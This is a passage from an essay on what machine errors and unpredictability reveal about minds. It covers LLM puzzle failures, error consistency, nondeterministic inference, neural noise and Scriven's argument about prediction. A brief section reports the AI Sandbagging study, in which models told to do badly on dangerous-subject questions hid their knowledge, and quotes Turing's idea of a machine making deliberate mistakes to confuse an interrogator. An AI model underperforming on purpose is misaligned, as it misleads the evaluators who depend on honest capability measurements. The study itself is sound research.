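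Lawsen also argued that the models had reached their output limit in the Tower of Hanoi or had stopped early to avoid a tedious answer. At about ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks but not for 13. One model ended its answer early with a note that the pattern continued. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

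But a limit on output length cannot explain the failures at eight disks, where the full solution takes only about 2,600 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues found that models typically made a wrong move after about 40 of the 255 moves, rather than stopping early with the list unfinished. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble with as few as four disks and often went back and forth indefinitely without breaking a rule.

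The short programs are better evidence that the models know the method, although the solution is in many textbooks and a model may be recalling it. Shojaee and colleagues compared using such tools to using software in an exam that asks students to integrate by hand.

### Slips in a long task

The models may also make occasional slips, and a longer puzzle gives them more chances to do so. If each move is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect solution is *p* raised to the power of the number of moves. The table shows this chance for a solver that gets 99.9 percent of its moves right.

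| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

This solver understands the puzzle as well with 12 disks as with five, so a sudden collapse in performance is poor evidence of pattern matching. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, proposed that a reasoning model should get worse gradually as puzzles grow, while one that matches patterns should fail abruptly. But they also give the formula behind this table, which produces a steep fall without any change in how the solver works.

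Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that independent slips do not fit the behaviour of real models well. They proposed that small inaccuracies build up in the attention mechanism, the part of a language model that determines how much each earlier token affects the next one. Once the total passes a threshold, the model produces a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy on a task of length *c* has two adjustable numbers. One, *r*, is a rate of noise, and the other, *q*, is roughly the number of directions in which the model can go wrong. If *q* is 2, the formula reduces to

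accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)).

When *r* is 0.0001, accuracy is 98 percent at length 50, 63 percent at length 100 and 22 percent at length 200. Raju and Netrapalli tested the general formula on three models with eight repetitive tasks and about 200,000 prompts. The formula fitted most of the results closely but failed completely on one task.

If they are right, the process that gives correct answers to short problems also gives wrong answers to long ones, and we need not suppose that reasoning breaks down at some point in between. But Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed within 50 moves when there were 12 disks and got past 100 when there were ten. A steady build-up of noise doesn't obviously explain why the first mistake came earlier in the larger puzzle.

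Newer models have shown the same general pattern. Utsho and colleagues gave nine kinds of puzzle to six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but dropped sharply beyond a certain size, which varied by puzzle. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview already have successors, so the sizes at which they failed may soon be out of date.

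*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built around a language model that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The system gave the model the method, asked for one move at a time, and repeated each request until one answer had come up several more times than any other. The model could make each move, but it needed this outside help to keep up a long sequence of them. People who disagree about whether it can solve the puzzle may be talking about different systems, the model alone or the model with this help.

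### Defining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) uses a machine's errors to cast doubt on its successes. A few exam questions can test whether a person understands a concept, because people misunderstand it in only a few ways and the questions are chosen to catch those misunderstandings. If language models misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do, a model could answer every question correctly and still not understand the concept.

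Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 percent of the time. When they then had to recognise examples of concepts they had just defined, they made 55 percent as many mistakes as blind guessing would. The comparable figure for writing and editing examples was about 40 percent. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly judged that the word did not rhyme.

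This is the best support for the reverse argument. A critic who only lists a model's blunders still has to explain why the things it does well don't show understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that its correct definitions were never good evidence of understanding. Descartes described a similar pattern, in which a machine does some things well but fails at others in ways that show it doesn't understand what it is doing.

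One reply is that people also recite definitions they can't apply, for example in exams. Another is that rhyme depends on sound, about which written text gives only indirect evidence, though this doesn't explain mistakes about game theory. GPT-4o could also evidently tell that its word did not rhyme, so it seems to have had some of the relevant ability and failed to use it when writing the poem. The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

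### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about her language, from performance, what she does with it on a particular occasion. Most people cannot follow the sentence "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died," although it obeys the ordinary rules of English. Given time and a pencil, they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat, and the rat died. Linguists therefore say that people know the rules but run out of memory when applying them.

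Grzankowski and colleagues make the same distinction for language models, following Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2024), Millière and Rathkopf warn that a model can fail a test of an ability it has. The test may require something extra, the model may have too little room to compute the answer, or one process inside the network may interfere with another. They also warn against dismissing a model's success just because it reached the answer differently than a person would.

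Comparisons between machines' errors and people's are easy to get wrong. Andrew Lampinen re-examined a study in which language models had done worse than people on sentences with nested clauses. Only the people had received training before the test. When he gave the models a few examples in the prompt, they did better than the people had.

Many language models could write essays but used to miscount the r's in "strawberry". Software first divides the text into tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", and the model receives a number for each token instead of the individual letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the mistake to a limit of perception rather than of thought. Asking a model to count the letters is a little like asking someone to count the threads in a curtain across the room.

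People's own lapses are another reason for caution. Adults who know the Ark was Noah's still answer when asked how many animals Moses took on it. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a riddle about a boy whose father dies in a car crash and whose surgeon then says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The usual answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models often gave that answer even when the riddle had been changed so that the mother died. People would be less likely to make that mistake, but in both cases a familiar question seems to prompt its usual answer too quickly.

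### When a reply becomes an excuse

A defender who can always blame a failure on some hidden obstacle can attribute any ability to anything. They could say that a broken calculator understands arithmetic perfectly but can't show it. To justify blaming an obstacle, the defender has to name it and predict that the machine will succeed once it is removed. The help that removes it must not also supply the answer. Pencil and paper meet this condition for the sentence about the rat, since they help with memory but contain no grammar.

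Some replies about language models meet this standard better than others. If models miscount letters because tokens hide them, a model should count correctly once the word is spelled out, which is roughly what happened when DeepSeek-R1 went through "DEEPSEEK" letter by letter. If the Tower of Hanoi is hard only because the answer is long, asking for a few moves at a time should help, but it did not help Gemini 2.5 Pro enough. The system that made a million correct moves is better evidence for the defender, but it gave the model the method and did much of the bookkeeping.

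Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a false-belief test similar to the one about the marble, in which somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and expects to find chocolate in it. Tomer Ullman changed the story so that the bag was transparent, and GPT-3.5 often still attributed the false belief to the person, who could now see the popcorn. Ullman concluded that the model probably did not understand other minds. Pi and colleagues later found that many such errors disappeared when the story spelled out what transparency implied. They thought the models had more trouble with the fact that people can see through transparent bags than with belief.

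That explanation is reasonable, and they tested it, but the extra sentence may also have nearly given the model the answer. A story no longer tests much if it includes what the person knows. A better test would include only the general fact that anyone can see what is inside a transparent bag, followed by a question about a glass jar or an open box.

Critics can also make their position impossible to refute by attributing every success to memorised text and every failure to a lack of understanding. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that it is unclear how much a new question must differ from those in the training text before a correct answer counts as more than memory. Changing the names in a story is probably not enough, but demanding complete novelty would be unfair, because people also do better on familiar kinds of problem. Critics should at least say in advance what success would change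 their minds.

### Comparing errors one by one

Two solvers can have the same score and make quite different mistakes. Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposed a way to measure this, which they called error consistency. Suppose a person and a machine each identify 80 of the same 100 pictures correctly. If their mistakes had nothing to do with each other, we would expect both to be right about 64 pictures and both to be wrong about 4, because

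0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

They would therefore agree, in the sense of both succeeding or both failing, 68 percent of the time by chance. Error consistency measures how far they exceed this, as a share of the most they could exceed it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If they actually agree on 84 pictures, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, and both are wrong about 12 pictures, three times as many as chance predicts. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures, and a κ of 0 means they share no more failures than chance predicts.

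Geirhos and colleagues compared the errors that people and image-recognition networks made on silhouettes, outlines and other altered pictures. People were fairly consistent with one another in which pictures they got wrong, and so were the networks, even when their designs differed considerably. But the consistency between people and networks was not much above chance. In 2021 Geirhos and other colleagues found that networks trained on much larger collections of pictures were closer to people, though a gap remained.

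The measure records only whether each answer was right or wrong. If a person calls a cat a dog and a machine calls it a teapot, they count as agreeing because both are wrong. The measure also becomes unreliable when there are very few errors to compare.

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, examined the wrong answers themselves. They used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles that each show a few coloured grids before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour every shape blue except the least common one, which becomes red. The most frequent wrong answer coloured the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third.

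LeGris and colleagues tried to recover the mistaken rule behind each wrong answer. They started with a short program for the correct rule, had a language model suggest small changes to it, and kept a changed program only if it produced exactly the wrong answer the person or machine had given. This worked for about half of the 7,402 wrong attempts by people that they considered, and for somewhat more than half of those by machines. A recovered program gives a rule that would produce the answer, but the solver may have arrived at it in another way.

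People and machines made similar mistakes. Both tended to use rules that were too simple, fitted only some of the examples, or relied on the wrong feature, such as position instead of rarity. The table compares two language models, one of which the researchers ran at three levels of effort.

| Model | Answers correct | Mistaken rules shorter by | Mistakes from using the wrong feature |
|---|---|---|---|
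| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25% | 29% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51% | 23% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72% | 19% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 12% | 64% |

The third column compares the length of the mistaken programs with the length of programs recovered in the same way from correct answers. Weaker models oversimplified more. People get about 60 percent of these puzzles right on a single attempt, and about 45 percent of their recovered mistakes came from using the wrong feature.

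LeGris and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to guess whether a person or a machine had made a given mistake. Each classifier's score was the chance that it would rate a machine's mistake as more machine-like than a person's mistake on the same puzzle, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores were 0.68 to 0.77 in the two settings where the model was less accurate than people, but in the two where it was more accurate, they were 0.57 to 0.63, not reliably better than guessing.

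Weaker models' errors were therefore easier to tell from people's. This counts against treating alien mistakes as a permanent feature of machines, since they may instead be a sign that a machine is weak. But the comparison covers only 56 puzzles and leaves out the mistakes for which the method found no program. Some differences also remained in the stronger models. People and machines tended to have trouble with different puzzles, while the models mostly had trouble with the same ones as each other. People more often left out a colouring step, and machines more often added needless arithmetic.

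Similar mistakes don't require similar minds. For example, almost any solver that stops searching early is liable to accept a simple rule that fits two of three examples.

### Which errors count as evidence

Some people use error against machines whichever way a test turns out. If a machine makes no mistakes, they call it a mere calculator, and if it makes one, they say that it doesn't understand. Probability theory does not allow both. Let *M* be the hypothesis that a machine has a mind, and *E* the observation that it makes a mistake in a certain test. Then

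P(*M*) = P(*M* | *E*) P(*E*) + P(*M* | not *E*) P(not *E*).

Our confidence before the test equals the average of our confidence after a mistake and after no mistake, weighted by how likely each result is. An average can't be higher than both numbers that go into it, so if a mistake would lower our confidence, the absence of one has to raise it.

Suppose a critic thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a machine has a mind and a 40 percent chance that it will make a mistake on a test. If a mistake would lower his confidence that it has a mind to 15 percent, a test without mistakes must raise it to 40 percent, because 0.15 × 0.4 + 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.30.

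The critic can avoid the contradiction by distinguishing kinds of mistake. Suppose he expects a perfect result with probability 50 percent, a bizarre mistake with probability 30 percent, and a human-like mistake with probability 20 percent. He can then consistently lower his confidence to 20 percent after either a perfect result or a bizarre mistake. But a human-like mistake must now raise it to 70 percent:

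0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.30.

Many critics may hold a view like this. Poe came close when he took the Turk's defeats as a sign of a human player. A critic who holds this view also has to defend treating a human-like mistake as strong evidence of a mind.

An error should lower our confidence in an ability only to the extent that the error is more likely without the ability than with it. Suppose a student who understands addition gets one in 20 new sums wrong, while a student who has only memorised old answers has to guess among four options and gets three in four wrong. A mistake on a new sum is then 15 times more likely from the student who memorised. A tutor who was 80 percent sure that a student understood should be only 21 percent sure after seeing such a mistake, because the odds in favour have fallen from 4 to 1 to 4 to 15. If the mistake is instead on a sum the student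 has practised, and both kinds of student get one in 20 of those wrong, the tutor's confidence should not change.

By this standard, one slip in 255 moves is weak evidence that a model doesn't understand the Tower of Hanoi, because a solver that understood it might well slip too. Failing to do better when the prompt includes the full method is stronger evidence, because someone who understood the method would usually benefit from having it. The same standard explains why "Tuesday" is a worse answer than 54.

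Evidence that a machine lacks an ability is weaker evidence that it lacks a mind. Most people cannot multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads, and no baby can solve the Tower of Hanoi, but they all have minds. To argue from a missing ability to a missing mind, a critic has to choose an ability that everything with a mind must have. Descartes thought the ability to cope with any situation was one, though it is doubtful that people have it either.

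### Mistakes made on purpose

A critic who treats human-like mistakes as evidence of a mind also has to consider how easily a machine can imitate them. In the sample conversation in Turing's 1950 paper, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After about 30 seconds, the interrogator receives the answer 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Forgetting to carry the 1 from the tens column to the hundreds column would produce this error. Turing did not comment on the mistake, but later in the paper he wrote that a machine playing the imitation game would deliberately introduce mistakes "in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator".

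A programmer could write a program that imitates human mistakes in arithmetic in a few lines of code. The program would find the correct sum, wait half a minute, and leave out a carry one time in 20. With a list of the sums that a particular person gets wrong, it could also fail on exactly those sums. Its error consistency with her would then be 1, but nobody would conclude that it thought as she did. Similar errors are therefore good evidence of similar thinking only if nobody has arranged for the errors to match.

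Language models complicate this, because they can pick up common human errors from their training text without anyone arranging it. This is less likely with the coloured grids, since people's wrong answers to those are presumably much rarer in that text.

Models can also fail on request. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij and colleagues (2024) told language models to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects and to answer others normally. The models' scores fell mainly on the dangerous subjects. Someone who saw only those scores would have concluded that the models did not know the answers.

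A feigned mistake is not evidence that a machine lacks a mind either. In the short program, the programmer decided which errors would look human. A machine that chose its own errors to suit a particular interrogator would have to predict what he would find convincing, which is much harder than addition. A father who deliberately loses at cards to his small daughter plays as badly as she does, but he may have to think harder than if he were trying to win.

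## How computers and brains become unpredictable

Someone who knows the fixed rules that a computer follows cannot always say what it will do next, even if the computer is small, and people are partly predictable. Yet people often treat unpredictability in itself as a sign of a mind, much as Poe did with the Turk. This view seems plausible on the assumption that anyone who knew a machine's rules could always predict it, while nobody could predict a person.

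### Fixed rules that nobody can guess

Turing set up a small program on the Manchester computer that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the output for an untried number. He allowed a thousand years, which he thought a reasonable time to discover how a machine behaves by watching it.

A thousand years is about 3.16 × 10¹⁰ seconds, which is enough for 1.58 × 10¹⁰ questions at two seconds each. There are 10¹⁶ possible numbers, so the questioner would cover

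1.58 × 10¹⁰ / 10¹⁶ = 0.00000158

of them, or less than two millionths.

This count alone doesn't make the program unpredictable. If the program added 1 to every number, an observer would guess the rule after three or four replies and could then predict the rest. The replies must also have no pattern that the observer can find. For instance, a program might square the number, keep the middle sixteen digits, and repeat this several times. Modern encryption similarly scrambles a message by a fixed rule, and as far as anyone knows, an eavesdropper without the key cannot unscramble it in a practical amount of time.

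Turing's program used only a thousand units of storage, which fixed its replies to ten million billion questions, but nobody could tell what the replies would be just by reading the program. The questioner could not predict them either, although anyone with a copy of the program could predict every reply by running it on another computer. Turing thought that philosophers and mathematicians overlook such cases because they assume that a mind that learns a fact sees all its consequences at once.

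### Small differences that grow

Knowing the rule may not be enough if you don't know exactly where the system starts. Take a number *x* between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replace it according to the rule

*x* → 4*x*(1 − *x*).

Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.9943. Suppose a second sequence starts from 0.3000000001, which differs by one part in ten billion of the whole range. The two sequences typically differ by about one part in ten million after 10 steps, and by about one part in ten thousand after 20. After about 33 steps, they are no more alike than two sequences that started from unrelated numbers.

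A little trigonometry explains the speed. If we write *x* as sin²*θ*, the rule gives

4 sin²*θ* (1 − sin²*θ*) = 4 sin²*θ* cos²*θ* = sin²(2*θ*).

Each step doubles the angle *θ*, so it also doubles any error in the angle. After 33 steps, the error has grown by a factor of 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, so an error that began as one part in ten billion is close to full size. Mathematicians call this sensitivity to small errors chaos. Measuring the starting number to three more decimal places allows only about ten more steps of prediction, because ten doublings multiply the error by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand.

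Turing gave a more dramatic example, in which moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre decides whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. He thought computers were free of this problem, because fairly accurate knowledge of a computer's state at one moment gives fairly accurate knowledge of its state later. He was right about small physical errors. A memory cell with slightly too little charge still counts as a 1, so the error does not spread. But a change of one whole digit can grow. If you run the rule above on a computer and mistype the tenth decimal place, you will get an entirely different sequence after about 33 steps.

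A computer differs from the weather because its state is a list of digits, which an observer can know exactly and copy. Most computers round to about 16 significant figures, so after roughly 50 steps the numbers they print are unrelated to the true sequence, although every run prints the same numbers. A second program that uses the algebraically equivalent formula 4*x* − 4*x*² will round differently, and its results will diverge from the first program's at about the same point.

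### Why a language model changes its answer

Large language models vary mostly because their users or operators want them to. At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software converts the scores into probabilities by the formula

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*),

where *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, the sum runs over all the tokens, and *T* is a setting called the temperature. It then picks a token at random with those probabilities. Suppose only two tokens are in play, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the software picks them in the ratio 73 to 27. At 0.5 the ratio is 88 to 12, and at 2 it is 62 to 38. A low temperature makes the favourite more likely to win, and a high one gives the others a better chance.

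The choices are usually only pseudo-random, so someone who knew the generator's starting number, the model and the prompt could in principle reproduce the whole answer.

Sampling can also explain why DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates when Kalai and his colleagues asked for a birthday. If many dates have similar scores, the software will pick a different one nearly every time. If an operator set the temperature to zero, the model would probably give the same date every time, but it would have no better basis for that date. Consistent answers are therefore poor evidence that a model has settled on a belief, since an operator can produce them by changing a setting.

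At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead picks the token with the highest score. The same prompt should then produce the same text every time, but on most public services it does not.

Computers round most of a language model's numbers to a fixed number of significant figures, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. For example, suppose a computer that keeps three figures adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4, so the total is 1000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 is 1008, which rounds to 1010. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that adding eight numbers whose true sum is zero in 10,000 shuffled orders gave 102 different totals.

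A user who sends the same question at a busy moment and at a quiet one may get slightly different scores. This happens mainly because a server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the software divides up the additions differently for batches of different sizes. Engineers had often blamed the processors, which do many additions at once and might combine the results in whatever order they finish. But when Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large multiplication on a GPU a thousand times, the results were identical to the last bit.

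A tiny change in the tokens' scores usually makes no difference to the text, because the most likely token is well ahead. When two tokens are almost level, a tiny change can reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on which one it wrote. Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The model produced 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. Of the 1,000 responses, 992 then gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

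After the engineers rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the rewritten software took 42 seconds to do a job that had taken 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar fix for another widely used program. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and type of GPUs also affect the output. In models that reason at length, a small rounding difference near the start can lead to a different line of reasoning and sometimes change whether the answer is right.

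Every part works as its designers intended, with no hardware fault of the kind that makes a processor return wrong results. The server is deterministic, since the same set of requests always produces the same set of answers. It looks random to a user because she cannot see other users' requests.

### Noise in the brain

Brains also vary. When an experimenter repeatedly gives a nerve cell the same input, the timing of the cell's signals usually shifts slightly between trials. Some of this variation may be deterministic, because the surrounding cells are never in quite the same state twice. The rest is noise, much of which comes from heat.

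A nerve cell signals by sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a fibre called an axon. The spike begins when the voltage across the cell's membrane reaches a threshold and many protein channels open, letting charged atoms, or ions, flow through. Heat keeps these proteins in constant motion, so single channels also open and close at random. *Stochasticity Versus Determinacy in Neurobiology* explains that when the voltage is already close to the threshold, even a tiny fluctuation can determine whether the cell fires. More channels reduce this noise, but no finite number would remove it completely.

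The random opening of channels by heat affects thin axons most. In an axon less than 0.3 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) across, a single channel that opens by chance can set off a spike with no input. Simulations suggest that these stray spikes would make an axon useless if it were much thinner than 0.1 micrometres, which is about the width of the thinnest axons found in animals. Heat therefore seems to limit how tightly a brain can pack its wiring.

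When a spike reaches the end of an axon, the axon may release a packet of chemicals that crosses a junction called a synapse and affects the next cell. Often it releases nothing. *Noisy Synaptic Conductance* puts the failure rate at about half for most synapses. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, cite the same figure for one kind of connection in slices of brain tissue. They also cite an estimate that in a living animal only about one spike in ten triggers a release.

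Nolte and colleagues studied what such noise does to a network in a computer model of a small piece of rat cortex, with 31,346 nerve cells and about 36 million synapses. They saved the simulation's complete state and restarted it twice from that point with different random numbers. Within 20 milliseconds, the difference between the two runs had grown to more than half its eventual size.

They then removed all randomness from the model and added a single extra spike in one cell. The runs still drifted apart until they differed about as much as before, though it took longer. Even a tiny electric current that moved most spikes by less than a twentieth of a millisecond eventually had this effect. The simulated cortex is therefore chaotic, like the rule for *x*, and would be very hard to predict even if every synapse worked perfectly.

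Yet the model responded reliably to some input. When weak signals arrived from the thalamus, which relays information from the senses, many cells fired at almost the same millisecond on every run. The input briefly overcame both the noise and the chaos. This result comes from a simulation, but the researchers had fitted its noise to measurements from real cells.

Noise from heat is a different matter from quantum randomness. A channel opens at an unpredictable moment because huge numbers of molecules are knocking against it, and nobody can keep track of them all. In classical physics those collisions would be deterministic, so noisy channels do not show that anything in the brain happens by pure chance. There is one uncontroversial quantum effect in vision, since light arrives at the eye in separate particles at random intervals, which matters in near darkness. The physicist Roger Penrose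 has made a much bolder claim, that thinking itself depends on quantum processes inside cells. Most physicists and neuroscientists doubt this, partly because warm tissue quickly disrupts delicate quantum states. Unreliable synapses give his claim no support, since heat and small numbers of molecules are enough to explain them. (Whether chance of any kind could make a choice free is a question for the section on fixed rules.)

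### Whether noise is any use

Noise sometimes helps with detecting weak signals, and a moderate amount works best. Suppose a cell fires only when its input reaches 10, and it has to distinguish a signal of 9 from a signal of 7. Without noise, it never fires for either. If the noise is equally likely to be anything from −2 to 2, the cell fires a quarter of the time for the stronger signal and never for the weaker one, so its firing indicates the stronger signal to the rest of the brain. If the noise ranges from −10 to 10, the cell fires 45 percent of the time for the stronger signal and 35 percent for the weaker one, and the difference is hard to detect.

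Scientists call this stochastic resonance. They have found it in the sense organs of crayfish and crickets, and in experiments a little added noise has helped paddlefish detect their prey and people keep their balance. Theory also suggests that noise helps networks of cells learn by moving them through more states, but the theory and the experiments do not yet fit together well.

Noise also does harm, and animals use energy to reduce it. A fly's light-sensitive cells account for about a tenth of the energy the fly uses at rest, and one benefit is a cleaner signal. Brains average over many cells and over time to reduce noise, just as von Neumann's machines used votes to reduce errors. The evidence supports some particular uses of noise, mostly in the senses, but not the idea that people can think because their brains are noisy.

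Much of the variation in what people do may come from the rough methods their brains have to use in complicated tasks, rather than from noise. These methods can turn small differences between situations into large differences in behaviour. A person may look erratic for much the same reason as the language model whose answers switched between Queens and New York City.

### How predictable people are

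People are bad at being random on purpose. In psychology experiments, people asked to make up a series of coin tosses tend to switch between heads and tails too often and to avoid long runs. In 20 tosses of a real coin, the chance of at least one run of four or more is about 77 percent, but many people would hesitate to include one in a made-up series. If someone switches 60 percent of the time, an opponent who always predicts a switch will be right 60 percent of the time.

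The mathematician Claude Shannon built a machine at Bell Labs in the early 1950s that took advantage of such habits. His colleague David Hagelbarger had built an earlier one. The player chose left or right, and the machine tried to guess which. It recorded what the player did in each of eight situations, such as after winning, repeating the same choice and winning again. If the player had done the same thing the last two times a situation came up, the machine predicted that he would do it again. Otherwise it guessed at random. This simple method beat most people who played against it.

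To beat Shannon's machine reliably, a player had to keep track of its memory, work out what it would predict and do the opposite. Few people could do this in their heads, so in this game a machine made of electrical switches could predict a person better than the person could predict it.

The most ambitious recent attempt to predict human behavior is Centaur, a Llama language model trained on more than ten million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychological experiments (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*). In many of the experiments, a participant chooses repeatedly between options that pay out at different rates and has to learn which is better.

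Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 percent of the participants and tested it on the rest. Its error on each choice was the negative logarithm of the probability it had given to the option the person actually chose. The error averaged 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. This means that Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64 percent (e^(−0.44)), and the specialised models gave it about 57 percent (e^(−0.56)). Centaur did better in all but one experiment. It also did better on some new variations, such as a game with three options, when no game in the training data had exactly three.

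In a study using economic games, participants had to predict the choices of either other people or an artificial player with similar statistics. Centaur was right 64 percent of the time about the people but only 35 percent of the time about the artificial player. The human participants had also predicted people better than the artificial player. The artificial player was therefore harder to predict for an observer with experience of people.

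Centaur's critics mostly dispute whether it resembles a mind. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues tested it and found its short-term memory and reaction times quite unlike people's, according to University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Science (2025) reports that it could recall far more digits than people can. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed its instructions to test whether it understood the tasks or relied on superficial statistical clues, and concluded that its understanding of instructions was fundamentally limited. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, says that it leads towards a model of "behavior sans cognition", and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that matching people's outputs does not show whether a system thinks.

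These criticisms don't undermine Centaur's predictions, and a model can predict people's behaviour without resembling them. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) raises the more relevant objection. Centaur is given a participant's earlier choices before it predicts the next one, and a model can do well at this by picking up the person's habits. When Centaur had to play without a person's choices to follow, its behaviour differed systematically from people's. Binz and colleagues had found a good match in three tests of this kind, so how closely Centaur matches people may depend on the task.

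Even taken at face value, 64 percent leaves many choices unpredicted, and choosing between two buttons in a laboratory is far simpler than choosing a career. The results show that people are partly predictable in simple, repeated situations, but not how predictable they would be to an observer with much better information.

### Someone who tries not to be predicted

Perhaps people have a special way of escaping prediction: finding out what somebody expects of them and doing something else. The philosopher Michael Scriven tried to prove this in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965). Suppose Ann wants to predict whether Ben will order soup or salad, and Ben cares more about proving her wrong than about his lunch. Ben has all of Ann's information, and the time and ability to work out whatever follows from it before he orders.

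If Ann's information implies that Ben will order soup, Ben can work this out too, so he orders salad. Her information has then implied something false. The same reasoning applies if it implies that he will order salad. Scriven concluded that her information must either contain a mistake or imply nothing about what Ben will choose.

Sealing her prediction in an envelope doesn't help Ann, because Ben can work out what she predicted. Changing it from soup to salad when she realises that Ben will do the opposite doesn't help either, because Ben will follow her reasoning through every change and respond to her final prediction.

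Scriven took the argument to show that determinism doesn't imply that everything is predictable, even in principle. He did not think it disproved determinism, because something causes Ben's choice, and we may be able to explain that choice exactly afterwards.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson pointed out that Scriven had assumed, without saying so, that Ann and Ben could both finish their calculations. They saw no reason to believe this. If Ann could not finish hers, her failure may only mean that she needed a better computer. Ben also has to finish his to know what to avoid.

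To see the difficulty, suppose that neither has a shortcut, so that each can find the result of the other's calculation only by going through it. Ann must work through everything Ben does and then write down her prediction, which requires

Ann's calculation > Ben's calculation.

But Ben has to work through everything Ann does before he can choose the opposite, which requires

Ben's calculation > Ann's calculation.

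They cannot both be true. If Ben has time for a thousand steps and Ann for a million, she can follow his calculation until he runs out of time, see what he falls back on, and predict it correctly. If Ben has time for a billion, Ann will run out of time before she reaches the end of his calculation and will have to guess.

For any predictor there could therefore be a person able to escape it, and for any such person there could be a predictor powerful enough to succeed. Scriven needed the stronger claim that some person could escape every predictor. That doesn't follow, just as every number has a larger one but no number is larger than all the others. He could have imagined a Ben who can calculate for as long as he likes, but Lewis and Richardson replied that we would then have to let Ann do the same. If each had to wait for the other, both would calculate for ever, and Lewis and Richardson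 did not accept that endless calculation is possible.

Their reply seems right. It leaves a contest that the side with more computing power wins, and Ben need not be human to take part. Scriven applied his proof to computers too, remarking that it would be easy to program one to want to falsify predictions. Lewis and Richardson also mention that a suitable robot could replace the person.

Even a device much simpler than a computer can be unpredictable if the predictor has to announce its prediction to the device. An electrician could wire a box with a lamp and two buttons, marked "will light" and "will stay dark", so that pressing the first button keeps the lamp off and pressing the second turns it on. No forecaster, however well informed, could press the right button. Yet anyone who reads the wiring diagram can predict what the lamp will do after each press, as long as they don't have to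 give their prediction by pressing a button.

Scriven also recommended the simpler strategy of letting a random device choose. With *n* options, a predictor then has only a 1 in *n* chance of being right. A computer with a source of physical noise can do this easily. A person who relies on her own idea of randomness will do worse, as Shannon's machine showed, but she can toss a coin instead.

### Surprise as evidence

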